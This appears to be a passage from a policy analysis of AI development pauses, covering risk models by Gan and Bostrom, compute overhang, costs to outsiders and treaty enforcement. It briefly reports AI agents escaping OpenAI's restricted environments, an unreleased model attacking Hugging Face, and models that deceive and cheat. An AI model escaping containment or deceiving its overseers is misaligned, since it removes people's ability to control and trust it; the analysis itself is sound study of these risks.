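In Gan's scenario, a pause in which nobody learns anything may or may not add risk, depending on when it begins, because compute keeps growing while the company waits.

A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, which is the state hazard from keeping a fairly safe model for 12 more months. When the company resumes, it has four times as much compute as when it stopped, and its research goes twice as fast as it would have from the same point without the pause. It therefore spends less time at the later levels of capability, where the state hazard is much higher, which subtracts 0.201. The cumulative hazard falls by 0.173 overall, lowering the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent.

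Starting the pause later changes little about how much risk it removes, but the risk added by waiting rises steeply because the company is holding a more dangerous model. The two amounts are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8. Any later pause raises the overall risk, and one that starts at month 15 raises it by almost 8 percentage points.

Steady slowdowns do worse than early pauses when safety research achieves nothing. Holding capability research to 7.7 percent of compute raises the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, because the company spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones. Requiring companies to do their research with 21-month-old models raises it by 17 percentage points, because that rule slows development most near the end.

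The same research cap lowers the probability by 59 percentage points if safety research is as productive as Gan's fitted value implies. That productivity also affects the case for the slowdown proposed in *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, which would spread the progress made in 2025 over 5 to 10 years. Such a slowdown avoids the need to choose when a pause should begin and end, but it is a worse choice than an early pause if researchers learn very little from the extra time.

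A limit on monthly risk can also increase the total risk. If safety research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value and full speed still carries a 75 percent risk, the limit of 4.9 percent a month raises the total risk by 20 percentage points. To stay under the limit, the company has to go so slowly that some capabilities arrive more than four years late, and a moderate monthly risk over that many months adds up to more than a high monthly risk over a few.

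### Compute overhang

Many opponents of a pause fear the faster progress that would follow an early one, even though it lowers the risk in Gan's calculation. They call it compute overhang. According to Astral Codex Ten, chips keep improving during a pause on training large models. When the pause ends, companies use all the new hardware at once, and capabilities jump instead of rising gradually. Researchers then have less chance to find and correct problems in weaker systems first. Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argued in 2023 that such a jump could concentrate immense power in one or a few AI systems.

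Gan finds a benefit where others see a danger because step hazard in the model depends only on how much capability a company gains, so a jump is no more dangerous than a gradual climb to the same level. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, the result can reverse. Step hazard is about 0.69, half of the full-speed total, so a 25 percent increase in it would cancel the 0.173 that the early pause saves. After the pause, the company moves through every level at least 35 percent faster than it would have at full speed. If the danger of a step rises in proportion to speed, even an early pause therefore increases the risk when no one learns anything from it.

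There are reasons to expect rushing to be more dangerous. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* considers a future in which jumps as large as the one to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking skills alarmed governments in 2026, happen every week or day. People would then have less time to oversee each new model. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) points out that both chips and better algorithms can accumulate during a pause, and that society would have had no chance to get used to weaker AI.

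The size of the jump is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. After a pause, a company could return to where it would have been without one, or progress could resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. AI Impacts expects an outcome between the two. Gan's model also produces one, with a 12-month pause at the start delaying the end of the takeoff by only 5.2 months.

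*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* finds that overhang is uncommon, so past technologies offer little support for a large jump in progress after a pause. Land speed records showed something like it, but the faster progress did not last. The comparison with AI is loose because in most industries a halt in development would also stop investment in equipment, while AI companies that stopped training stronger models would still buy chips to serve their customers.

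*Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that a pause is harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra safety research prevents. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety removes almost 90 percent of the later hazard, so it would still be well worth it even if the subsequent jump doubled the step hazard. Overhang is therefore most serious for pauses that produce little safety knowledge, such as one in which all compute goes to serving customers.

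A regulator could also prevent the jump by limiting how fast companies resume. Under the policy that leaves 2 or 8 percent risk, the company returns to its original pace and uses the extra compute for safety research. Such a limit would be hard to keep in place after the pause. The AI Futures Project worries most about an international agreement that holds for years and then collapses, because large amounts of unused compute could suddenly go into AI development.

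In 2023 Sam Altman used the overhang argument to justify OpenAI's speed, according to *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. OpenAI then set out to build far more computing hardware, which makes any overhang larger. This is a good reason to doubt that overhang was ever OpenAI's main concern, though it isn't evidence about whether overhang would happen.

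### Pausing early or late

An early pause leaves safety researchers with only weak models to study, while a late one means dangerous models exist for longer. Many people in the 2023 debate hoped to avoid both problems with what Astral Codex Ten calls a surgical pause. The leading developers would stop just before AI became dangerous and wait for slightly less time than a rival needed to catch up. The plan could fail if nobody recognises the right moment or knows how far behind the rival is.

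Bostrom would often wait even longer, until companies have built artificial general intelligence (AGI) but have not fully deployed it. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point, because researchers can examine the actual system and use its abilities in their work. He assumes that safety progress will be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and much slower after that. For many of the risk levels he considers, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. He counts only the interests of people alive today, some of whom would die during a delay, so his analysis favours shorter pauses than one that also counts future generations.

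In Bostrom's model, the best pause is longest when safety research is moderately productive. Very productive research makes the system safe so quickly that a short wait is enough, while very unproductive research gives little reason to wait. Bostrom also prefers to base the end of a pause on safety test results, so that a developer would deploy sooner if the system kept passing and later if it kept failing. The tests in his model can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

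Gan also allows for research that becomes more productive as models improve, but usually finds that an early pause is best. The table shows how much a 12-month pause lowers the 75 percent risk if the pause shifts research compute to safety and if development later resumes at its original pace.

| Productivity of research by the end | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best start | Reduction if the pause starts at once | Reduction at the best start |
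|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only if later research is much more productive and half of the early knowledge also becomes useless. Even then, starting at once is only 3 points worse. Starting too late can be far worse than that. AI reaches half of its final capability only at month 15.1 of 18, and from month 15.9 an extra month of waiting at the usual rate of safety research raises the risk. A government that needed a few months to agree that it was time to start could easily start too late.

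Bostrom and Gan differ partly because they disagree about how dangerous an undeployed system is. In Bostrom's basic model, an AI catastrophe can happen only when the developer launches the system. In Gan's model, the most capable system has a state hazard of about 0.6 a month by the end, so keeping it for one more month would carry a risk of roughly 45 percent. Bostrom accepts that the world might become more dangerous around this time and shortens his pauses to account for it, but even doubling the ordinary death rate would add far less risk than Gan's state hazard.

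The attack on Hugging Face in July favours Gan's assumption, since it came mainly from an AI model that OpenAI had not released. It was much less harmful than the events in either risk model, so it does not support a figure as high as 45 percent. But a late pause would need far better containment than OpenAI had in July.

Gan measures time from the point when AI fully automates software engineering, so the results do not settle whether to pause before then. The AI Futures Project, which devised that milestone, is confident that aggressive pacing would be good once AI reaches it. In August 2026, some of its members thought starting immediately would clearly be good, while others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good. Starting early would set a precedent and give regulators practice. A government that planned to wait might also change its mind, or fail to notice the milestone until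 companies had passed more dangerous ones. Bostrom, however, sees a risk that an early pause would look pointless and make people less willing to support a later one.

A trial of moderate pacing is a reasonable compromise, and everyone at the Project supports it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, similarly wants society to build the ability to slow AI development before it knows whether it will need it.

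### Why extra time may be worth more in 2026

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, and he compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Under Gan's formula, a pause in 2023 would therefore have had little effect in either direction, because the state hazard of those models was tiny and research on them would have added little useful knowledge. Belrose objected at the time that a pause would force researchers to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. That objection is much less convincing now, because a pause would leave researchers with models that can deceive, cheat and attack computer networks. However, Amodei does not estimate how much each month of research would reduce the risk, and he was writing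 as the head of a company that sells these models.

AI can also do more of the research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 members of the company's research teams, in which the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Axios reports that OpenAI said in September it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern". If safety knowledge accumulated four times as fast as in Gan's scenario, researchers could halve the later hazard in two months instead of eight.

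The poll is weak evidence for such a large change. It covered research of all kinds and asked people to judge their own output, which they can easily overestimate. More output also does not reduce the hazard proportionally. Gan assumes that using 20 times as much compute for safety research makes a company learn only 2.7 times as fast.

OpenAI's 11-day halt in September, when AI agents found ways out of the company's restricted environments, is more concrete evidence that AI assistance can produce useful safety work within days when success is easy to check. In this case, the test was whether an agent got out. It is far harder to check whether a model will keep pursuing the goals its developers intended after it becomes much more capable, and finding flaws quickly is little evidence of progress on that problem.

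Even if AI speeds up safety research, a pause is still needed, because AI speeds up capability research too. If both go four times as fast, a company reaches each dangerous level of capability in a quarter of the time, with about as much safety knowledge as it would have had without the speedup. During a pause, only safety research moves ahead. Carlsmith similarly argues that even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment work, it still matters how much time they have. Some of that work also requires experiments that each depend on the result of the last, so adding more AI researchers cannot fully replace extra months.

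## What a pause costs people outside the AI companies

Patients, workers and savers are among those who would lose from a pause, and they would have no say in it. How much they lose depends first on what the pause covers. People keep the services they already have if developers only stop making models more capable, but lose them at once if governments also force companies to withdraw existing models, as the Trump administration did with Anthropic in June. Barnett and Scher's Halt and the harshest policy in Gan's model would also interrupt service, but most other proposals would leave today's products on sale.

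Those products still have a lot of unused value. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks AI frozen at its current level would still transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did, according to a summary of an interview with him by Rodriguez and Cox. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* points out that mainstream businesses adopt AI slowly and that few can make full use of the newest models.

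A pause could even improve existing services. IFP, the US think tank that published the recommendations by Fist, Khan and colleagues, wants any pacing to move compute and staff away from the riskiest research. Some would go to safety work, and the rest would serve customers or build applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A ban on new data centres would instead hold back useful applications along with dangerous research.

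### Growth, jobs and savings

A pause delays whatever only stronger models can do, and estimates of the growth at stake differ widely. Amodei has predicted that US growth will rise from about 2 percent a year to between 10 and 15 percent. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), written by an Oxford academic, calls such forecasts an illusion. It argues that AI might double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, but that total output would then rise by only 20 percent because these sectors make up about a fifth of the US and British economies.

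If AI would raise annual growth from 2 to 10 percent, a pause that delays that increase by a year leaves output about 7 percent lower than it would have been. If AI would instead add 20 percent to output over ten years, a year's delay leaves output less than 2 percent lower. Both figures assume that all the extra growth comes from models that do not exist yet. Growth from wider use of existing models would continue during a pause.

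RAND, a US research organisation, compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them completely. RAND treats its results as an upper bound on the economic gain, because it assumes that developers in Agent World have already made advanced AI safe. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", but that people can enjoy the growth only if they avoid the risks.

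Investors and construction workers could lose sooner. Salon's *The double-edged sword of AI data centers* (2026) reports a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that AI accounted for 92 percent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. Without data-centre construction, the economy would have grown by only 0.1 percent. These figures overstate what a pause would cost, because without AI, investors would have put some of the money elsewhere. Companies would also still need data centres to serve customers during a pause, though perhaps fewer. Finished data centres employ few people for their size, so most of the jobs at risk are temporary construction jobs.

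The stock market is more exposed. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* reports that S&P 500 companies gained nearly $33 trillion in value between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and September 2026, mostly at firms that depend on AI. Many people hold these shares through their retirement savings. After Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, a tentative recovery in chip shares ended, leaving the main chip index 19 percent below its June peak. But interest rates were also rising, and cheaper Chinese models were taking customers, so the fall is a poor measure of what a slowdown would cost. The Oxford academic in The Korea Times expects the market to crash whether or not anyone pauses. If that is right, only the extra losses from an earlier or worse crash would count as a cost of pausing.

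Some governments' plans also depend on AI. A former adviser to the British government said "There is no plan B" for growth, according to MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like*. Britain plans to use AI more widely in the National Health Service, though much of that work could probably go ahead with existing models.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Delayed medical treatments may be the largest cost of a pause. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. In his paper on timing, which counts only people alive now, he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk. The patient might do better to wait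 for a more skilful surgeon, but each day of waiting carries a small risk of death.

His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises average life expectancy when

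(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97 percent.

This tolerance of risk depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom then allows for a delay, during which safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which research reduces the remaining risk. Each extra year removes some risk, but more people die before the cures arrive. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

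P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and that is the best time to launch. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and P is about 19 percent. A developer whose system starts with a 50 percent risk should then wait 9.4 years, and one whose system starts at 20 percent should wait eight months. Even after the best possible delay, the developer accepts nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. Faster research would justify a much safer launch. If it removed half the remaining risk each year, P would be 3.4 percent.

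The next versions of the model change how people value the years they might gain. The table keeps safety progress at 10 percent a year and adds one change at a time.

| Assumption added | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year they lie ahead | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
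| Each extra year of life is worth less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The last change reflects the fact that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years.

The most detailed versions let developers choose how fast to reach AGI and include the safety windfall that Bostrom expects once it exists. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research removes 5 percent of the risk a year until it arrives. If the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, the best course is to build AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then wait 1.3 years before launching it. If the risk starts at 80 percent, the best launch date is more than two years after AGI would have arrived anyway. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to pause before full deployment. This advice is much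 less attractive if an undeployed system can cause a catastrophe.

A longer pause would be justified if fewer people died from ordinary causes. In that five-year scenario, with an initial risk of 50 percent, the best pause would last 6.3 years instead of 1.3 if other medical advances had already cut deaths to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch. Bostrom thinks AI short of superintelligence might help produce such advances. A pause that leaves existing AI available to medical researchers could therefore lead to fewer deaths than one that withdraws it.

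The best length of delay also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a later one, while a healthy young person can wait longer. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off favors a shorter delay.

### The break-even for a year's delay

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* compares the lives lost to a delay with the lives saved by reducing extinction risk. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. If safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about 60 million more deaths. Lowering the probability of extinction by 0.75 percentage points would save the same number of lives on average, because 0.0075 × 8 billion is also 60 million. Counting only people alive now, a year's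 delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

The exact threshold is somewhat lower, because superintelligence would save those 60 million people only if the launch went well. If launching now carries a risk of P₀ and launching in a year carries a risk of P₁, waiting saves more lives when

0.9925 × (1 − P₁) > 1 − P₀.

The delay has to remove about 0.6 percentage points of risk if the starting risk is 20 percent, and about 0.4 if it is 50 percent. Carlsmith also allows 0.1 percentage points a year for other existential catastrophes that superintelligence might prevent, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

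Bostrom's models use a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, more than three times the actual rate. This gives the right average of 40 remaining years of life, but it puts too many of the deaths in the next few years, so his models exaggerate the harm of a short delay. With a death rate of 0.75 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, his formula gives 6 percent instead of 19 as the risk at which to launch. For a wait of decades, 6 percent is too low, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

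The break-even is low enough that it will not decide the question for many people. Someone who accepts the AI Impacts survey's median of 10 percent, and treats all of it as risk of extinction, should favour a year's delay if it removes about 7 percent of that risk. An early pause in Gan's scenario removes far more than that if safety research is productive. But the sceptical forecasters who put the risk at 0.12 percent by 2100 could never justify a year's delay this way, because their whole estimate is smaller than the reduction needed to break even. A pause that raises the risk, as a late one can in Gan's model, does not break even at any death rate.

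### Objections to the calculation

The break-even calculation assumes that superintelligence would quickly prevent nearly all deaths. Discussing systems slightly weaker than AGI, Bostrom notes that new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take time to reach the whole world, but in his models mortality drops as soon as superintelligence launches. A fixed lag would not change the break-even much, because if cures always arrived ten years after launch, a year's delay would still postpone them by a year. The share of deaths AI would prevent matters more. If it would prevent half of them, the break-even would be about half as high, and it would fall further if ordinary research found some of the same cures during the pause.

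The models compare only long life with death, but a reader who replied to Bostrom online pointed out that the people who control a superintelligence might instead hold everyone else in permanent servitude. Any chance of this makes an early launch less attractive if a delay would reduce that chance.

Future generations are missing as well, which Carlsmith calls "a morally glaring omission". In 2003, Bostrom argued that once future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. Carlsmith gives future people a lot of weight and concludes that a well-coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence for at least a few years. But if the danger from AI is 1 percent or less, he thinks other existential risks that build up during the delay might outweigh the gain.

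Counting future people in full also has uncomfortable results. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 times as much as a million lives. By that estimate, even so small a cut would outweigh the 60 million deaths during a year's delay. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, recalls being extremely uneasy about policymakers taking Bostrom's claim literally. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes counting future people this way. It opposes giving extinction an extraordinary moral weight that would exempt AI from the methods people use to judge housing policy or medicine.

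Häggström's strongest objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient agrees to an operation and risks only one life, whereas whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, but doubts that they would, since he expects most people to refuse to accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. The objection is strong, but it also applies in part to a pause. A patient who dies waiting for a cure has not agreed to the delay, even if a majority voted for it.

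Bostrom replies that it is useful to work out what follows from a moral position without endorsing it, and that deciding which date is best overall would involve other factors. Häggström considers this a way to avoid responsibility for conclusions that read like policy advice. That is a fair complaint about phrases such as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but it does not make the break-even less useful. A temporary pause is usually harder to justify when only people alive today are counted.

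### Power held by the enforcers

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, even if a perfect one would be desirable. Companies might spend time on paperwork that doesn't improve safety. If the pause caused a recession, people could become pessimistic and more willing to fight over what remains. If governments exempted national security, AI work could move from companies to the military, where fewer outsiders would oversee it and a small group might use AI to seize power.

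Power is also Carlsmith's main worry. He is less concerned about regulation within one country, because a regulator can stop a project without owning any AI, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. No neutral body has that kind of authority over the United States and China. An international pause might instead depend on one dominant country, or on a coalition that develops AI in a single shared project. Whoever was in charge could then hold the most powerful AI and decide whether anyone else may build it.

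The AI Futures Project's Plan A would divide this power between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and put all AI chips in secure data centres that both could audit. Each could then check the other, but together they would have great influence over every country that needs chips. Research on algorithms would be harder to police than chips. Carlsmith thinks enforcers would need surveillance that he finds "extremely scary" to be confident that nobody anywhere was secretly developing better algorithms.

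Nobody has measured the risk that a pause would concentrate power in the bodies overseeing it, and doing nothing carries a similar risk. IFP warns that if a leading company automates its research, its internal models could become far more capable than any available to the public. That would give the company a great deal of economic power, and perhaps an advantage in cyber operations. A pause might prevent this, so the risk of concentrated power under a pause should be compared with the risk without one. Carlsmith suggests splitting oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to be open about their work, and setting dates on which their powers expire.

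### When a temporary ban lasts

Expiry dates also guard against a pause that never ends. Some moratoriums on technology have been short, but others have lasted. In 1974 biologists suspended certain genetic engineering experiments, and most of that work soon resumed under safety guidelines. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for what was meant to be three months. Within months it decided to give up nuclear power, and it closed its last reactors in 2023.

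Bostrom describes two ways a pause on AI could keep being extended. People tend to put off frightening things when they are imminent, so they might postpone the launch each time it approached. The people in charge might also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. He thinks the danger of indefinite extension is smallest when a leading company pauses alone, because that pause ends once a rival catches up. It is greatest under a strictly enforced global ban, because development could not continue anywhere.

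How bad a permanent pause would be depends on what someone values. Suppose that launching today carries a 20 percent risk of extinction and that a pause has a 5 percent chance of never ending. If only the life-years of people alive today count, as in Bostrom's model, the pause has to lower the risk by about 4 percentage points to make up for the chance that it never ends, compared with 0.6 points to make up for a year of deaths. But someone who mainly wants humanity to survive would find a permanent pause much less bad than extinction, because people would go on living much as they do now.

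The conditions for ending a pause affect the chance that it becomes permanent. Carlsmith warns against demanding a formal proof of safety or near-total agreement among experts, because either might never come. He prefers rules that apply at each new level of capability and that developers can realistically meet before moving on. Such rules make a permanent pause less likely, but they depend on safety tests that people can trust.

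### What people gain from extra time

Estimates of what a pause costs rarely include its benefits to outsiders, apart from a lower risk of catastrophe. The labour market is one example. According to Mint, a business can quickly replace staff with AI or take longer to redesign jobs and train people to work with it. Heavy spending on new models pressures AI companies to raise revenue fast, which favours replacement. The Korea Times reports an estimate by an Oxford academic's research group that automation could threaten up to half of all jobs in Britain and the United States, although a job that AI could do may still survive.

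The speed of job losses matters even if the total stays the same. Suppose AI displaces 12 million workers and 3 million a year can find new work. If the losses are spread over two years, 6 million people are still unemployed at the end. If they are spread over four years, almost everyone finds a new job soon after losing the old one. Slower progress would therefore help even if no one prepared. A complete stop followed by a jump would help only if workers and employers used the time to prepare, and they might not do so for models they had never seen.

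Extra time could also help people who defend against attacks. AI can already design working genomes for viruses, and IFP worries that faster progress would leave less time to prepare countermeasures. It wants companies and governments to move resources from the research being slowed into stronger cybersecurity and biosecurity. These defences would protect people from criminals and hostile states as well as from AI that escapes control. The benefit is smaller if attackers can already do serious damage with existing models, because a pause gives them more time too.

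Voters and legislatures also need time to decide how much authority to give AI. Carlsmith thinks a slower pace could help countries adopt AI while keeping the checks and balances that limit their governments. A pause would also make it possible to seek something like the consent Häggström asks for. IFP adds that if serious harm came before a pause, a frightened public might demand hasty, draconian measures, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres, that would be worse for outsiders than a carefully designed pause.

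## Whether a pause can be agreed and enforced

A pause gives people extra time only while the countries and companies with the best AI keep to it. A leading country could make its own companies pause without waiting for an agreement if its rivals were far enough behind.

### One country pausing alone

How long the leading country could pause depends on how quickly its closest follower would catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a second country to the model of an AI takeoff. The follower advances by doing its own research and by copying what the leader has already worked out. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it adds less as the follower gets closer.

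Suppose the leader is 60 points ahead on some scale of capability, and the follower gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from copying. The follower is then six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower slows down as it runs out of things to copy. Halfway there it gains only 6 points a month, and by the end only 2. If its own research adds a points a month, copying closes a share d of the gap each month, and the gap starts at G, the follower catches up after

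T = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

months. With a = 2, d = 8/60 and G = 60, that is about 12 months, twice the original lead.

Gan's main scenario uses the same two figures, a six-month lag and 12 months for the follower to catch a leader that has halted. Both follow the AI Futures Project, which puts the lag at four to eight months. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) thought that the nearest Chinese company might need only around six months to catch up if the US paused. Their figure is simply the length of the US lead, and doesn't allow for the follower slowing down when it has less to copy.

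If copying matters as much as Gan assumes, a domestic pause also slows foreign rivals. In the main scenario, copying initially provides 81 percent of the follower's progress. But nobody has measured that share, and Gan infers it from the six-month lag and the 12 months, so the model is not independent evidence that copying matters this much. The model also implies that the follower's own research achieves only what the leader could with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, which seems low for China. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count that attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 5.5 percent, to China.

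A follower that relies less on copying catches up sooner. A follower six months behind would take 7.6 months to catch up if copying provided 41 percent of its progress, and six months if copying provided none. A shorter lead also leaves less time. By the formula above, a follower three months behind would need about six months, even if copying provided four fifths of its progress.

In the main version of Gan's model, a 12-month pause in the leading country, with its research compute moved to safety, lowers the world's risk of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. This version assumes that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because that country can stop the other's AI from doing harm. If the second country's takeoff also has to run its course, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. Nearly all the benefit of one country pausing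 alone therefore depends on whether the first to complete its takeoff can prevent harm from the other's AI.

| Policy in the leading country, while the follower races | World's risk if the danger ends with the first country's takeoff | World's risk if both takeoffs run their course |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moves to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute serves customers | 71% | 96% |
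| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Companies may use only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

If we consider only the leading country's companies, the risk cap lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule on older models lowers it to 68 percent. But both rules slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff, when its models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up with dangerous models of its own. Amodei's proposed waiting period is a mild rule of the same type, so this is a reason to want other countries to adopt it too.

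A leader that slows its capability research without stopping can still lose its lead. In Gan's model, the leader has to spend about 0.85 percent of its compute on capability research to stay ahead. If American companies coordinated with each other and ignored foreign rivals, they would choose 0.06 percent, and the follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months.

The leader can gain more time by making itself harder to copy. Halving the rate of copying extends the 12 months to 14.9, and a pause that uses the extra time lowers the world's risk to 18 percent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as tighter controls on chip exports might, extends it only to 13.3 months and lowers the risk to 24 percent. Gan does not estimate what either would cost, but the result supports Anthropic's decision to use part of its delay to protect its models from theft.

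### Why an agreement might hold, and for how long

If both countries pause for 12 months, the world's risk falls to 27 percent, barely lower than when the leader pauses alone. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. In Gan's main version, the risk is 7 percent with a joint pause of 24 months and 2.3 percent with one of 36 months.

Each country would still be tempted to cheat. In Gan's example, a country scores 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other never responds, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without monitoring, each country scores higher by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 1.0 instead of 2.5.

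Monitoring can change this, because if the honest country finds out in time, it resumes development and the cheat scores only 1.0. Let p be the chance of catching a cheat in time. Cheating then scores 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p on average, or 3.2 − 2.2p, while honesty scores 2.5. A country will comply if p is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

The honest country has to respond before the cheating country overtakes it, and Gan calls the time it has to do so the response window, w. If monitoring would uncover a secret programme at a rate of m times a month, the probability of detecting it within the window is p = 1 − e^(−mw), so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed to keep p the same. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 points it gains when both pause instead of racing. At the costs in the example, the window has to be at least 6.89 months.

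The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, because the follower would need that long to catch a halted leader. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later would go faster. The window shrinks to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. It falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either country, even though the leader's visible lead has not changed.

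| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The honest country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and copies nothing | Never |

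Matched safety research makes cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable, so both countries will pay more to protect it and have less to gain from cheating. With cheaper monitoring, the limit is 31.8 months because the pause is due to end at month 36, which by then is sooner than a cheating country could catch up. Plan A's five-year pause is longer than any period in the table.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the scores and monitoring costs for illustration. The example also assumes a country wins once it passes the other's frozen models. If governments care only about who completes the takeoff first, a follower has much less reason to cheat, because a leader that resumed on schedule at month 36 would still finish first.

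Deterrence also offers limited protection. A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make honesty the better choice, but 68 percent of attempts would succeed if a government tried anyway. Even the most monitoring that both countries would pay for would miss about half of the attempts at the start. A government that could not tolerate a single secret takeoff would want far more monitoring.

A more dangerous race can also make an agreement harder to keep. When Gan replaces the milder risks in the example with those from the takeoff model, racing carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. An honest country that discovered cheating would then prefer to keep waiting, so its threat to resume racing becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly. In the model, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, and nothing deters cheating before month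 6.1.

The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates. The window shrinks because compute grows, so an agreement that limited the number of new chips would slow the shrinking. Gan's model does not include such limits.

### What inspectors could check

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI allows limits on chip production. No one in its coalition, led by the United States and China, could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the code in writing at the data centre.

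Most of the checking concerns chips, because they are expensive and few companies can make them. Computing power is usually measured in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building. A developer with only 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned amount of training. Within 120 days of joining, each country would hand over a register of its chips' locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

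Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory those chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. If a factory refused tracking, the coalition would stop it from making AI chips.

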